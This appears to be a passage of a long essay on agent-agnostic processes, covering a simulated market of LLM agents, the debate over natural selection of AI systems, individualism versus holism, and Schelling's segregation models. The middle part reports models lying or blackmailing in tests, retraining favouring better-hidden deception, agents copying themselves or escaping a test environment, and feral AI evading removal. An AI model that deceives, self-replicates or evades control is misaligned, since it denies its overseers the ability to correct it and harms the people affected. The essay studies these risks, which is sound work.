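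These are averages over ten runs in each condition. The neutral condition had no money, and each round the program replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents. Accuracy still rose by 29 points. In the Price equation's terms, this rise came from transmission or chance, since being accurate didn't help an agent get copied. The rise wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests, but ten runs are few, and the model may well make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. Selection therefore accounts for only part of the improvement in the accuracy market. The token market is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy collapsed there even though rewriting seems to have pushed it up.

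Accuracy fell in the token market, even though nobody charged for it, because accuracy and length are correlated traits, characteristics that change together because they have a common cause. The model does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, and the steps use tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between the two traits was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create it. By the end, prompts in the token market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check the work.

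Breeders know that selecting for one trait can change others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began selecting foxes for tameness, and some of their descendants also had floppy ears and patchy coats, though biologists still argue about how much of this came from the selection. An economist who designs a market has the same difficulty, because putting a price on one trait can change others that nobody was watching.

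Within these limits, the result was agent-agnostic. In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, and no token run finished above any accuracy run in either accuracy or length. But Pilgrim and colleagues did not test how robust the process was. They could have added careful agents to the token market halfway through to see whether those agents went bankrupt, as the arithmetic suggests they would.

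The experiment shows that selection can do this, but not how often it does in real markets. It used one model and one kind of task, with payment rules that Pilgrim and colleagues designed and some settings they adjusted in a pilot. The agents did not trade, talk or set prices. Above all, the token market had no customers who checked the answers. A company buying arithmetic from these agents would soon notice that nine in ten answers were wrong, but it might not notice poor legal advice or a weak literature review for years.

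### When the model makes the difference

Every agent in that experiment used the same model, so it couldn't show what would happen with a different model in the same role. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had compared models in a 2024 study of the donor game, in which one player gives up resources and another receives twice as much. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, the better half of the agents survived each of ten generations and gave advice to the newcomers, who then devised their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5.

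The rules were the same for all three models, but the choice of model affected the result, so the process failed the substitution test. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition, so they couldn't tell how much of the change came from selection and how much from the way each model turned advice into a new strategy.

Gupta and colleagues found similar differences in a simulated common resource, where some models sustained cooperation better than others. Agents decided how much to harvest and whom to punish for taking too much, and they voted on a harvest limit. They had no table of payoffs, so they had to learn from results and from how others were doing. In a simpler version, with agents that followed fixed formulas, cooperation faded once the researchers switched punishment off, as Ostrom's work on fisheries would suggest.

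Selection can therefore be agent-agnostic within a population of similar agents and still depend heavily on which population it acts on. A company that replaces its staff with copies of a single model changes both the amount of variety available for selection and the kinds of changes newcomers tend to make when they copy existing practices.

### The dispute over dangerous AI evolution

Dan Hendrycks argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that competition between companies and between armies will subject AI systems to natural selection, because the systems vary, new versions resemble old ones, and successful ones spread. He expected this to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and promote their own survival, even if most developers wanted something else.

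In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accepted that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argued that it has become much less Darwinian because intelligent people choose which systems to keep. They compared it to the domestication of dogs, which became friendly because breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept those dogs from breeding, without anyone understanding their genes. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry wrote that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

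Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that advanced AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. They disagreed with him about how close that is and whether competition between companies already amounts to it.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Its example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for computer memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved in it without anyone designing them.

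They thought some techniques were getting closer to this, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the program keeps the promising versions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that people still choose the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce. He is right about this system. But the tests measure only coding, and Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows how other traits can change in the meantime.

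Müller and colleagues also questioned whether anyone controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and a platform may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry answered that medieval farmers also bred crops without central direction, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. He added that if a company breeds a system to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as with cigarettes.

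This answer counts against the claim that AI systems are becoming selfish, but it doesn't rule out Critch's concern. The Production Web could arise without selfish software if owners kept choosing whatever helps them compete. Selection can also cause harm that the breeder doesn't want. No one in the token market wanted wrong answers, but a buyer could have produced the same result unintentionally by choosing the cheapest agent. Differences in buyers' tastes also offer less protection when every buyer faces the same costs.

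Another disagreement is over whether greater intelligence makes AI systems harder to control. Müller and colleagues argued that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur that don't affect control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could let them escape control. Boudry pointed out that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write code and use the internet could do harm simply by being good at the wrong task.

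Boudry thinks a model that lies or blackmails in a test is mostly continuing a story learned from human writing. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology helps spread the genes behind it, whereas a deployed model gains nothing comparable by deceiving. Developers also tend to retrain models that deceive. These are good reasons to doubt that such behaviour evolved, but it can harm people whatever its origin. Retraining works only on deception that developers can detect, so it could favour models that hide it better.

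Boudry summarized his criticism in a letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the article. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeders of complex systems can judge only outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry responded that dog breeders had the same limitation for thousands of years. The comparison leaves out scale, because a dog with a hidden fault might bite a few people, but millions of copies of a model would all have the same fault.

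The reply also cited reports that AI systems had copied themselves unprompted and had spread by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that this behaviour didn't evolve, but argued that it could start uncontrolled evolution. One of Boudry's readers made a similar point about agents that ran on OpenAI models, broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious loss of control, but it would have been evolution only if versions of the agents had also inherited the successful tricks and spread because of them.

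Inheritance could also work differently in AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers systems that design their own successors, so that change no longer depends on random mutation. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, AI systems could pass on what they had learned as well as what they started with. Both possibilities make the transmission term in the Price equation more important. A system that wrote its successor's instructions could change a trait in one generation, while selection alone would take many.

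If AI systems did go feral, Müller and colleagues expect that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but parasites need their hosts to survive, and feral AI might not need people. Boudry acknowledges that humans hunted several large animals to extinction, though he thinks domesticated AI systems would help people resist.

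The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that regulators should plan for the worst when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry objects that precaution can lead to deaths, as when governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which is much of what his opponents want. They also want central human control over all reproduction of AI systems, which would be very hard to enforce on open models that people have already downloaded.

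*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests making the argument less dependent on intuition by assessing whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on its prompts or memory, vary them, face selection, and act on the outside world through tools such as browsers or cloud accounts. Developers of high-impact agents would have to record each version's ancestry and prevent agents from buying computing power or deploying themselves. By these criteria, the agents in the simulated market had inheritance, variation and selection, but the researchers' program made all the copies, and the agents' only tool was for submitting answers.

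## Can a process explain an outcome without its agents?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, accuracy collapsed although no agent meant to be careless. The payment rule explains the collapse better than anything a single agent did. Methodological individualists like Weber hold that a rule or a market can only start an explanation, which must go on to cover what individuals do and believe. Holists hold that facts about groups, structures or systems properly explain some social outcomes. According to the philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel, this argument was liveliest around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s.

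Critch gives two explanations of human extinction. The dispute is relevant to the agent-agnostic one because it attributes extinction to competitive pressure without mentioning anyone's actions.

### Only people act

Weber thought sociologists should treat states and companies as the results of the actions of particular people, because only people have motives that a researcher can understand. He had no objection to saying in conversation that a state has plans or that a company is worried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* explains that, in his sense, a cough is only behaviour but apologizing for it is an action.

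The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in the 1940s. A statistician might find that the price of wheat varies with the date of the first frost. We understand this pattern only when we learn that an early frost shrinks the harvest, so buyers compete harder for grain and farmers compete less hard for buyers.

Individualists can explain outcomes that nobody intended. Hayek's example is a path through a wood. The first person takes the easiest way and flattens the undergrowth, which makes that way slightly easier for the next person. Eventually the walkers make a path that nobody planned. Almost any group of walkers would have made one, and if one of them strayed, the others would keep wearing down the path. The process is therefore agent-agnostic, yet Hayek's explanation mentions only what each walker sees and does. An individualist can accept that such processes exist, and objects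 only to explanations that name the process without describing how it works step by step.

The philosopher Karl Popper made the doctrine famous with his attacks on grand theories of history, but he left most of its defence to his former student J. W. N. Watkins. Watkins called an explanation "rock-bottom" if it explained a large-scale fact in terms of individuals, and "half-way" if it explained one large-scale fact by another. He accepted that half-way explanations, such as one relating inflation to unemployment, could be true.

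The relationship between inflation and unemployment became one of the best arguments for including agents in explanations. For much of the 1950s and 1960s, inflation tended to be higher in years when unemployment was lower, and some economists thought a government could reduce unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned that this would work only while workers failed to expect the inflation. Once they expected it, they would ask for higher pay, and employers would no longer have a reason to hire more of them. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9 percent and unemployment of about 8.5 percent. Oil prices had also jumped, so this wasn't a clean test, but someone who knew only the two rates would have had no warning that the pattern could break.

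In the 1980s, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster added an objection aimed at Marxists, some of whom claimed that capitalists keep a "reserve army" of unemployed workers to hold wages down. But each employer gains by hiring another worker who brings in more than the wage, while the cost of slightly higher wages falls mostly on his rivals. All employers might benefit from unemployment without any of them having a reason to maintain it. Elster saw the same problem in Marx's hope that workers would revolt, since revolution is dangerous and each worker would be safer leaving it to others.

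Critch mostly avoids this mistake, because each company in the Production Web automates for its own gain. He comes closer to it in version 1d, where the program that builds free homes receives subsidies from other programs, which benefit when the public thinks well of them all. But each program would benefit from the better reputation even if it didn't contribute, so in a story driven by competition, Critch has to explain why any of them contributes.

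### Coleman's diagram

The American sociologist James Coleman expressed the individualist demand as a diagram, known as Coleman's boat because of its shape. It has one social fact at the top left, another at the top right, and two facts about individuals below and between them. In Coleman's best-known example, the social facts are Protestant doctrine on the left and capitalism on the right. The lower two facts are the values of individual Protestants and the way they worked and did business.

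An arrow across the top represents only the claim that the doctrine led to capitalism. Coleman wanted three more arrows, running down from the doctrine to the values it gave believers, across from those values to their conduct, and up from everyone's conduct to the economy.

Coleman thought Weber had neglected the step from individual actions to social outcomes. A merchant who reinvests his profits doesn't make a capitalist economy on his own. He needs people who will work for wages, courts that enforce contracts, and customers. If everyone in a region became thrifty at once, the merchants might not find enough buyers. Knowing why individuals changed is therefore not enough to explain the combined result of their changes.

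For the Production Web, the top left is competitive pressure and the top right is an economy that runs without people. On the way down, a company loses orders to automated rivals and its managers conclude that their human staff are too slow. They might instead blame the product, or not notice the loss because profits are still good. On the way across, they buy automation software, unless a union agreement, a regulator or an important customer stands in the way. On the way up, enough companies do this that hardly any production needs people. Even if most automate, some tasks may remain too hard for software, and workers who lose their jobs may buy less, giving automated companies less reason to expand.

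*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* covers parts of all three arrows but gives no evidence about how often real companies take each step. As Alchian's argument implies, an industry can also automate through closures alone. Suppose 30 of an industry's 100 equal-sized companies have automated management, and five years later half of the companies in the industry do. Perhaps 20 managers saw rivals winning orders and bought the software, making 50 automated companies out of 100. Or perhaps no manager changed anything and 40 of the companies with human managers closed, leaving 30 automated companies out of 60.

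In the second case, the managers' beliefs would explain little, since all the managers carried on as before. An individualist could still trace the closures to customers who preferred cheaper suppliers and banks that refused loans.

### Explaining a practice by its effects

Individualists are especially suspicious of functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by its effects, as in the claim that the state survives because it serves the ruling class. Elster complained that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". He also thought Marxists made them impossible to refute by choosing the time scale afterwards. If a law helped employers immediately, they could say it served capital, and if it hurt them, they could say it served capital in the long run. The Factory Acts, for example, could be said to benefit employers later by preserving the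 workforce. But if a state survives because of what it does for employers, the early harm should weaken it before the later benefit arrives.

Elster took aim at a principle he found in the work of the sociologist Robert Merton. In the summary given in AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, it holds that when a social phenomenon has beneficial effects that nobody intended or recognized, those effects can also explain it. Elster thought this left out the most important step. He set five conditions for explaining a practice by its effect on a group:

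1. The practice has the effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice don't intend the effect.
4. The group doesn't recognize the effect, or doesn't recognize that the practice causes it.
5. The effect keeps the practice going through a causal feedback that passes through the group.

The third and fourth conditions only distinguish functional explanations from ordinary ones, in which people do something because they want the result. The explanation depends on the fifth, which Elster thought social scientists usually took for granted. Among the few arguments he found with the right form was the one Friedman and other Chicago economists made about selection among firms, though Winter doubted that this feedback works as well as Friedman assumed.

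G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, thought Elster asked too much. He argued that functional explanations rest on consequence laws of the form "whenever a practice would have a certain effect, the practice comes about". For example, if firms grew in every industry where larger scale would cut their costs, and didn't grow elsewhere, we would have good reason to think they grew because of the savings. We could think so without knowing whether owners calculated the savings, copied one another, or went bankrupt if their firms stayed small. Similarly, long before Charles Darwin explained how it might come about, people could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cohen called an account of how the effect brings about the practice an "elaboration", which could describe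 either people's intentions or a process of selection.

Elster replied that a regularity alone can't show this, since a third factor might cause both sides of it. Cheap loans, for instance, might make large machines affordable, so that larger scale would cut costs. They might also lead owners to expand for prestige. Firms would then grow wherever growth saved money, but not because it saved money. Cohen could answer that every causal claim has this problem, and that researchers can deal with it here by comparing industries with and without cheap loans.

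Cohen seems right that we can have good grounds for a functional explanation without knowing the mechanism. But those grounds come from many comparable cases, and Critch has none, because nobody can compare fifty economies that automated fully with fifty that didn't. His argument therefore has to meet Elster's fifth condition directly, by showing how the feedback works.

Two possible loops in the Production Web give different results.

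| Elster's condition | Automation spreads because it lowers companies' costs | Goods are cheap because cheapness protects companies from antitrust cases |
|---|---|---|
| The practice has the effect | Critch assumes so | Yes, if courts judge by consumer welfare |
| The effect benefits the group | Yes, if buyers reward low prices | Yes |
| Nobody intends the effect | No, managers usually intend it | Yes, as Critch tells version 1a |
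| The group doesn't recognize it | No | Unclear |
| The effect keeps the practice going | Yes, if cheaper companies win customers and grow or others copy them | Not shown |

The first loop is sound but limited. It fails the third and fourth conditions, but this only means that the managers' intentions explain part of the outcome in the ordinary way, and selection could explain the rest.

The second would be a mistake. In version 1a, cheap goods make it hard to bring a case against the companies, which helps the web survive. But the companies would sell cheaply anyway, because buyers prefer low prices. The legal protection would explain the low prices only if it also helped keep prices low, for example if courts broke up the more expensive companies and left the cheaper ones alone. Critch doesn't claim that it does.

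Critch also leaves much of the first loop unspecified. He says that competition favours faster production, but not how much business a faster company gains, or whether companies mainly copy one another or close. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees on a cold night, but not if someone removes a wall, and an engineer can estimate the largest disturbance it can correct. Critch's comparison doesn't provide a similar estimate for competition.

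### Whichever molecule strikes

Most holists today accept that social facts depend on individuals. A football club can't become a golf club unless its members change what they believe, what they do or how they are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* notes that hardly anyone still thinks societies have powers that override those of their members. Holists argue that we can't always replace a social explanation with one about individuals without losing something.

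Their first argument is that social facts are multiply realizable, meaning that many different arrangements of individuals can produce the same one. A congregation can belong to a church with or without bishops and meet in a cathedral or someone's kitchen. Competitive pressure can take the form of a lost contract, an angry letter from shareholders or the threat of a takeover, so no single description of what people think and do could replace the term "competitive pressure".

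This shows that the term is useful, but not that pressure causes anything. An individualist can reply that each church and each lost contract has its own explanation in terms of the people involved. Holists can ask why explanations should stop at people. If smaller parts always explain better, we should explain a manager's actions by her brain cells rather than her motives, and then by chemistry rather than brain cells. Few individualists want this, so they need a better reason to prefer explanations about individuals than the fact that societies are made up of them.

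The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a more positive argument, which they called program explanation. Suppose that water boils in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks because one molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break it. If that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have broken the glass. The temperature didn't itself break the glass, but it ensured that some molecule would, much as a computer program ensures that some electrical event happens inside the machine.

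They applied this to crime. If crime goes up after unemployment rises, a researcher could in principle list the people who lost their jobs, became desperate and stole. The list would show who brought about the increase. Explaining the increase by unemployment implies that if those people hadn't turned to crime, others would have. Critics answered that the better explanation depends on what one wants to know. For example, a judge needs the burglars' names, but a minister of employment probably doesn't.

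The flask is a particularly favourable case because it contains so many molecules that any one hardly matters. Societies often have far fewer actors. In the Production Web, one company develops the software that can improve the management assistants. Suppose each company that could take such a step has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others.

| Companies able to take the step | Chance that at least one does so this year |
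|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

If there are a thousand companies, it makes sense to say that somebody was bound to take the step, but if there are only five, the explanation has to mention who did. The figures also depend on the companies deciding independently. If all thousand share a reason to refuse, such as a professional code that forbids the step, perhaps none of them will take it.

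### A test for "agent-agnostic"

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, agreed with individualists that political events result from what individuals think and do. But they argued that a social explanation is required when social regularities are "robust to changes in their individual-level realization", or microrealization-robust. For a regularity to be robust in this way, the system must have both individual and social levels of description, individuals must be able to bring about the same social fact in many different ways, and the social fact must have the same effect whichever way they do it.

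They start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. In their example, the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit failed partly because it had so many parties with no common interest. It would have succeeded with few parties and a common interest, but it would still have failed with other delegates whose opinions were somewhat different. By this test, the number of parties and their lack of a common interest caused the failure, and the delegates' particular attitudes did not.

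List and Spiekermann thus come close to a precise definition of what Critch means by "agent-agnostic". A process is agent-agnostic if the link between a social cause, such as competitive pressure, and a social effect, such as automation, holds regardless of which individuals bring about the effect or how they do so. In this example, the definition requires both that the industry would still automate if different managers faced the same pressure and that it would not automate if the pressure disappeared.

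Critch's stories concern only the first comparison. If a state monopoly with no rivals automated as quickly, because its managers liked the software or wanted fewer strikes, then competition didn't make the difference. Marx's evidence from the cotton trade raises the same doubt about competition, since English owners lengthened the working day most violently when they had least to fear from foreign rivals.

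Like the substitution test, the definition does not require recovery after a disturbance, so a single failed summit can meet it without any control loop. The definition also makes agent-agnosticism a matter of degree. The Copenhagen summit might have failed with most delegations but succeeded if the leaders of the largest emitters had reached an agreement before arriving. To find out, a researcher would have to look for summits where leaders had reached such an agreement beforehand.

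A process can survive the replacement of its agents but still break down when their beliefs change. Replacing every American worker in 1960 with another who also expected stable prices would probably have left the old relationship between inflation and unemployment intact. That relationship broke down because people came to expect inflation, including many who had been working all along. An automation process could be similar. Any manager who automates only because she expects her rivals to do so may stop if she learns that they won't.

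Expectations can also help create a process. Jedlička gives the familiar example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment neglect how people interpret what is happening to them. If investors think companies with human managers are doomed, they may stop lending to them and prove themselves right. If voters see automation as a threat, they may demand laws against it. The same economic change could produce either reaction, so we can't predict the outcome from economic pressure alone.

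### Knowing when a process will fail

Holists have good arguments that an explanation doesn't always need a mechanism. The philosopher Harold Kincaid points out that "a ball hit it" is a satisfactory explanation of why a window broke, even from someone who knows nothing about glass. Every mechanism also contains smaller mechanisms, so an explanation that had to include them all would never be finished. Adding a mechanism can also make an explanation less general. The philosopher Julian Reiss notes that an increase in the money supply tends to raise prices by many routes, so an explanation that describes one route covers fewer cases.

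The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Van Bouwel's example of why the French Revolution broke out in 1789 rather than 1750. By 1789 the state was short of money after the American War of Independence and under growing economic pressure from England. Van Bouwel thinks this fully answers the question, and that describing what individual revolutionaries believed wouldn't improve the answer.

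Researchers can sometimes use statistics to rule out a cause without knowing anyone's motives. When violent crime fell sharply in the United States in the 1990s, New York and San Francisco saw similar declines despite very different policing, which is evidence against policing strategy as the cause. If researchers showed that crime fell because there were fewer young men, this would be a real discovery regardless of the remaining criminals' motives.

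These explanations all concern things that have already happened, but mechanisms become more important when conditions change. Someone who knows only that sealed flasks crack when the water boils can't tell whether a thicker flask will crack too. If they also know that the steam pushes on the glass, they can estimate how much pressure it will bear, and will think of taking out the stopper. Similarly, Jackson and Pettit's link between unemployment and crime may hold in a country with no unemployment benefit and disappear in one with a generous benefit. No one could learn this from the first country's statistics, but an account of why people without work steal would suggest it.

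Critch's forecast is about conditions that have never existed, so the holists' defence helps him less than it helps a criminologist or an economist who studies prices. Competition has mechanised many kinds of work, but people have always remained as owners, buyers or workers elsewhere. A mechanism that explains the past cases may depend on those people. For example, a factory that replaces its weavers with power looms gains because customers have wages to spend. Critch expects companies to keep trading with one another when few such customers remain, and he may be right, but past cases like weaving can't confirm it.

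The mechanism doesn't have to go all the way down to individual beliefs. Some holists point out that social phenomena come in different sizes, so the behaviour of companies can explain what happens to an economy. A researcher could look at how purchasing departments choose suppliers, how soon a company that is slow to respond loses its contracts, and how lenders then react. This would often be enough to show whether the companies mainly copy their rivals or go out of business.

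The two possibilities call for different remedies. If managers automate because they expect their rivals to, a public commitment that they all believe could stop the process, perhaps without much enforcement. If automated companies grow by underselling everyone else, their rivals' promises won't restrain them, and stopping the process would require a law that binds every company, as the Factory Acts did.

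## What agent-based models can test

In an agent-based model, many simple agents follow rules, and the researcher observes the pattern they produce together. She can rerun the model as often as she likes, keeping the rules and changing the agents, which is a substitution test on an artificial society. Nobody can do this with a real case, for example by rerunning the English cotton trade with kinder mill owners. Smaldino and McElreath's model of laboratories is an agent-based model, and the best-studied example is a model of where people live.

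### Twelve houses round a pond

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling worked out by hand how people sort themselves when they care about their neighbours' colour. His method is simple enough to follow on a small scale.

Suppose twelve households live round a pond, six red and six blue. Each is content if at least two of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, share its colour. A discontented household moves to the nearest spot where it would be content, going clockwise if two are equally near, and the others shuffle along to make room. At first the colours alternate, so everyone has two neighbours of each colour and nobody wants to move. Then the sixth and seventh households swap houses for reasons unrelated to colour.

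| Stage | Households, clockwise | Discontented | Neighbours of own colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R B R B R B R B R B R B | 0 | 50% |
| After the swap | R B R B R R B B R B R B | 4 | 42% |
| After two moves | R B R R R B B B B R R B | 3 | 50% |
| After five moves | R R R R B B B B B B R R | 0 | 75% |

The last house stands next to the first, so the pond ends up with a red half and a blue half. No household sought this division, and every household had been just as content with the original mixture. The divided pattern is also harder to disturb than the mixed one. If a red and a blue household on the border swap houses, one of them is outnumbered and moves back past the other, which restores the border. The moves of discontented households destroyed the mixed pattern, but they act as a control loop that protects the segregated one.

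Schelling used the same rule with 70 people in a line, each of whom wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to share their colour. At first 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, and 81.5 percent of neighbours shared a colour. He also put 138 people on a board of 208 squares, where the share of like neighbours rose from about half to four-fifths or more.

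When Schelling changed the starting positions and the order of moves, the maps differed but the degree of separation was similar. The colours can stand for any two groups that people can tell apart. The result is the same whether a household dislikes the other colour, enjoys its own, or simply doesn't want to be outnumbered, as long as it moves at the same point. Schelling warned that one usually can't infer people's motives from the pattern.

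But he held other features fixed. In these experiments everyone of the same colour made the same demand, nobody anticipated anyone else's move, moving cost nothing, and people did not act together. Once two groups have separated completely, a household willing to live where only a quarter of its neighbours share its colour won't be the first to move into an area where it would be alone, but a group of such households could move in together.

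### Fifty-four versions of the rules

Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2026), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, tested how much the results of Schelling's model depend on how people choose a new home. The simulated people searched the nearest vacancies first, favoured closer ones, or searched the whole city at random. They accepted any vacancy, any improvement, or only a home that fully satisfied them. They could inspect one vacancy, a large number, or as many as they liked, and in half the versions several people could share a site. These options combine to give 54 sets of rules. Most of the work used a city about 100 squares across and neighbourhoods that reached ten squares in every direction.

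For each set of rules, Boke and colleagues raised the smallest share of like neighbours that people would accept (the threshold) and recorded when the city changed.

| Sets of rules | What happens as the threshold rises | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The city becomes segregated, usually at a threshold between 0.35 and 0.5, and stays so | People accept any improvement |
| 20 | The city becomes segregated, then mixed again at a threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 | People accept any vacancy, or only a fully satisfactory one |
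| 10 | The city stays mixed | People look close to home, and either accept any vacancy or inspect only one |
| 10 | The result depends on how far people search | People favour closer vacancies |

In 20 of the versions, the city becomes mixed again even though people are demanding more neighbours of their own kind. If half the squares are full, each person has about 157 neighbours, and in a random city the share of like neighbours will rarely be more than a few points from half. People who insist on 70 percent find no vacancy that qualifies and stay where they are, so the city remains mixed and almost everyone in it is dissatisfied. If people take any vacancy instead, they keep moving and the city never settles. When Boke and colleagues let people move to a slightly better home on the way to a satisfactory one, the city no longer became mixed again.

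Two equally intolerant populations can therefore produce one segregated city and one mixed city, depending on whether people move only to places that satisfy them or to any place that is an improvement. Segregation begins at a threshold of about 0.35 when people search the whole city, and at about 0.45 when they search only nearby, because their moves then disturb only the neighbourhoods close to their own. With Schelling's neighbourhood of eight squares, the threshold is about 0.3. Small neighbourhoods vary more by chance, so more people start out dissatisfied, and each move changes the mixture more.

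Of the 54 versions, 34 become segregated at some threshold whatever the search radius. Nobody chose the 54 to represent how real people look for homes, so this proportion isn't a probability. Boke and colleagues think that only the 14 versions with a single shift capture the behaviour Schelling had in mind, and call the others seemingly pathological. That label is fair for versions in which people demand the impossible and never compromise. But a family on a waiting list for public housing may well see only one nearby vacancy, which is one of the conditions under which the simulated city stayed mixed.

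### Whether people need a threshold

In Schelling's model, households leave when fewer than 50 percent of their neighbours are like them and otherwise stay, whether the share is 50 or 90 percent. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare (2006) argued that high segregation occurs only if people have such thresholds. Their simulated cities largely stayed mixed when people responded gradually to each change in the neighbourhood. They also found gradual responses in survey answers from the Detroit Area Study and the Multi-City Study of Urban Inequality. They concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain high segregation.

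Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, then rebuilt the simulation and got different results. Both teams used a standard formula for choosing among homes, in which the probability of moving to home j is

pⱼ = e^(βF(xⱼ)) / Σₖ e^(βF(xₖ))

Here xⱼ is the share of neighbours at home j who belong to the person's own group, F is how attractive that share is, and the sum covers all available homes. β is the weight of attractiveness relative to chance. If β is 0, people choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the most attractive home.

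Van de Rijt and colleagues show the effect of β with a city of two districts, East and West. Suppose 60 percent of reds live in East and 60 percent of blues in West. Everyone chooses a district again each round, and a district's attraction is the share of one's own colour in it. A red then picks East with probability e^(0.6β) / (e^(0.6β) + e^(0.4β)).

| Round | Reds living in East if β = 1 | Reds living in East if β = 3 |
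|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
| 3 | 51% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% |

The two districts mix if β is below 2 and separate if it is above 2, even though nobody's preferences have a threshold. Bruch and Mare had reported results for gradual preferences only at β = 1. At that value, people with threshold preferences pick an unacceptable home 27 percent of the time if there are as many acceptable homes as unacceptable ones. In the full simulation, van de Rijt and colleagues found high segregation with both kinds of preference once β was above 3. They wrote their program twice, with different programmers and languages, and report that Mare eventually acknowledged the error.

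In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2009), Bruch and Mare agreed that gradual preferences can segregate a city when β is high enough. They said that such preferences produce segregation faster than thresholds do, but not more of it. This could explain part of the disagreement, because van de Rijt and colleagues stopped their simulations after a million steps, when a faster process would appear to produce more segregation.

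The survey answers suggest that real preferences are strong enough to segregate the simulated city. Among white respondents, the weight on the share of white neighbours was about 11, well above the level needed. Black respondents found a neighbourhood most attractive when roughly 55 percent of the residents were Black. But respondents were judging imaginary neighbourhoods, and someone choosing a real house also has to consider its price and distance from work.

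People who prefer a mixture can also segregate. Van de Rijt and colleagues simulated a population that liked an even mixture best, valued a neighbourhood entirely of its own group a quarter as much, and placed no value on one entirely of the other group. The groups segregated if people noticed small changes in the mixture and rarely chose by mistake, but stayed mixed if people responded only to thresholds. The segregation collapsed when the value of living only among one's own group fell towards zero. So segregation can persist through large changes in what people want, including whether they want diversity at all, and still depend on a slight preference for living only among their own group over living only among the other.

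### What could happen and what did

Schelling didn't claim to have explained the American ghetto. He left out organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and wrote that his own subject might rank third in importance, after these two. The statistician Cosma Shalizi admires the model but says in a note, *The Schelling Model* (2012), that it has nothing to do with how American racial segregation began. For much of the twentieth century, white homeowners signed covenants not to sell to Black buyers, and lenders refused mortgages in Black districts. These practices would have separated Black and white residents even if nobody had cared about their neighbors' race.

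Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, distinguishes models that reproduce a phenomenon, explain it or suggest an intervention. Schelling's model reproduces segregation from mild preferences, which refutes the claim that only strong prejudice or deliberate exclusion can cause it. Explaining segregation in a particular city requires more evidence, since a segregated map is equally consistent with covenants, poverty and mild preferences. These causes can also combine. Schelling thought income differences might separate people enough to make them conscious of colour, after which their choices could complete the separation. Removing the income differences might then leave the segregation in place.

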